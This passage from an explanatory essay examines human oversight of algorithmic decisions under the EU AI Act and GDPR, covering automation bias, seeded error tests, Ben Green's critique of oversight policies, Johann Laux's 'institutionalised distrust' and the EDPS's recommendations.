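Often nobody knows what the right decision was. In one example, the provider of a hiring system promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer could call this a failure or a fair result, and EU discrimination law doesn't necessarily follow the provider's threshold. Inviting one more woman would have raised that figure to 100%, so a single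 shortlist this small is poor evidence either way.

They also warn that a provider worried about Article 14 might make the opposite error and encourage reviewers to distrust the system, for example by displaying doubts about its reliability. Reviewers would then reject correct outputs more often, harming the deployer and the people affected. In terms of the review formula, the Act mentions a cause of a low catch rate but does not cover the false correction rate.

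Laux and Ruschemeier note that the science of automation bias is unsettled, so a precise rule might have required the wrong remedy. They argue that Article 14 obliges providers to reduce the bias, not just mention it, because it requires oversight to be effective. They read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty over the things they control. They propose a clause in the standards that would require companies to keep up with research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases.

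Seeded tests would avoid part of the enforcement problem, because a regulator that knows a reviewer missed 17 of 20 planted errors doesn't need to know what the reviewer was thinking. These tests work only where experts can agree that a planted case is wrong, so they suit averaged wages better than borderline shortlists. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to impose the cost.

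Another objection is that Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets providers exempt their own systems. A listed use is not high-risk if the provider judges that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". The Act does not define proper review, so providers could avoid the high-risk rules by adding a nominal reviewer, much as organisations can avoid the GDPR's limits on "solely" automated decisions. The loophole is limited, because listed systems that profile individuals always count as high-risk, and these include most systems that score applicants and claimants.

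Complying with the AI Act also does not settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR. A bank could train its clerks, give them authority and warn them about automation bias, and the score might still determine every loan decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that these could remain automated decisions under Article 22.

### Green's case against oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the American technology policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies and argues that they rest on "an uninterrogated assumption: that people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making". The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm by reassuring the public about flawed systems and creating a "loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and to shirk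 accountability".

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting a system. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. Michigan would have had to show before October 2013 that its investigators could recognise an innocent claimant from an averaged wage. A trial on a few hundred old files with known outcomes would probably have ended the plan.

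Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. This gives Green's argument only limited support, because a pair that does worse than the better of the two can still beat the software alone, as in the heart-sound experiment. The review also found gains where people were better than the AI to begin with. Its result therefore counts most heavily against having weak reviewers oversee strong systems, whereas Green is mainly concerned with flawed systems.

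Human review may also have purposes besides accuracy. If Article 22 protects people from becoming the object of a machine's decision, someone should hear an accused driver even if hearing drivers never changes the error rate. But this argument supports only reviews in which someone listens, so it doesn't justify the clicks of Cigna's medical directors or the review by two Uber employees who never contacted three of the drivers.

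Johann Laux, one of the critics of Article 14, proposes what he calls institutionalised distrust. Democracies don't assume that officials are honest and competent, so they limit terms, divide powers and let courts intervene. Laux would apply the same attitude to the people who oversee algorithms. As the EDPS summarises his six principles, organisations should justify each system, rotate overseers, have several people decide, keep mandates narrow, let those affected go to court, and be open about how the oversight works, including the results of tests. Laux accepts Green's premise that overseers fail, but tries to compensate for their failures. He concedes that his approach would not guarantee risk-free systems.

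### What the EDPS recommends, and on what evidence

The EDPS agrees with Green that some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, should be rejected rather than left for reviewers to correct. For other systems, most of the measures it recommends concern the organisation around the reviewer. The paper is not a legal interpretation, and its evidence varies in strength.

Reviewers need enough time, and they need more for a judgement than for a simple classification. The EDPS cites a 2017 paper on aviation for the argument that automation bias can get worse when people must decide quickly. This supports the general point, but a bank or benefits office can't tell from it whether three minutes is enough. To find out, it would have to time its own reviewers on planted errors.

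The EDPS paper recommends stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours. Its example is social media moderators, who may have seconds to judge violent or abusive posts and often get no psychological support. This is a good reason to treat them better, but the paper cites no comparison of their accuracy with that of moderators who have better working conditions.

Poland's job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the formal power to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. The advisers also had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to intervene. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires human overseers to have "authority", but this will protect people in the advisers' position only if regulators look at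 what happens to those who use it.

Human oversight may fail even when managers support it. The European Commission's research centre ran experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals, some of whom received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers who favour the outcomes a biased system produces will not correct it, however much time and authority they have, which makes the problem hard for a law on oversight to address.

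The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wants clear interfaces that give reviewers time to react and make them think. It suggests that even the colours around a decision can push people to accept it, but cites no experiment on this. The evidence on explanations is better, but mixed. In one study, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for fictional patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Another study found that simple explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard. The results may be compatible if the explanations in the second study made the answer easier to check, while those in the first only made it easier to believe.

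Training should show reviewers examples of the system failing. The EDPS cites research in which seeing such failures during training reduced automation bias, and Skitka's lesson about specific errors also had some effect. An employer could therefore do more for Article 14's "awareness" by showing a new reviewer ten of the system's worst mistakes than by defining automation bias for them.

The EDPS defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible positive effect on outcomes. It calls for standard metrics to assess this but doesn't propose any. If the standards bodies adopted that definition for Article 14, they would need at least a catch rate and a false correction rate, and companies would have to start planting errors to measure these rates.
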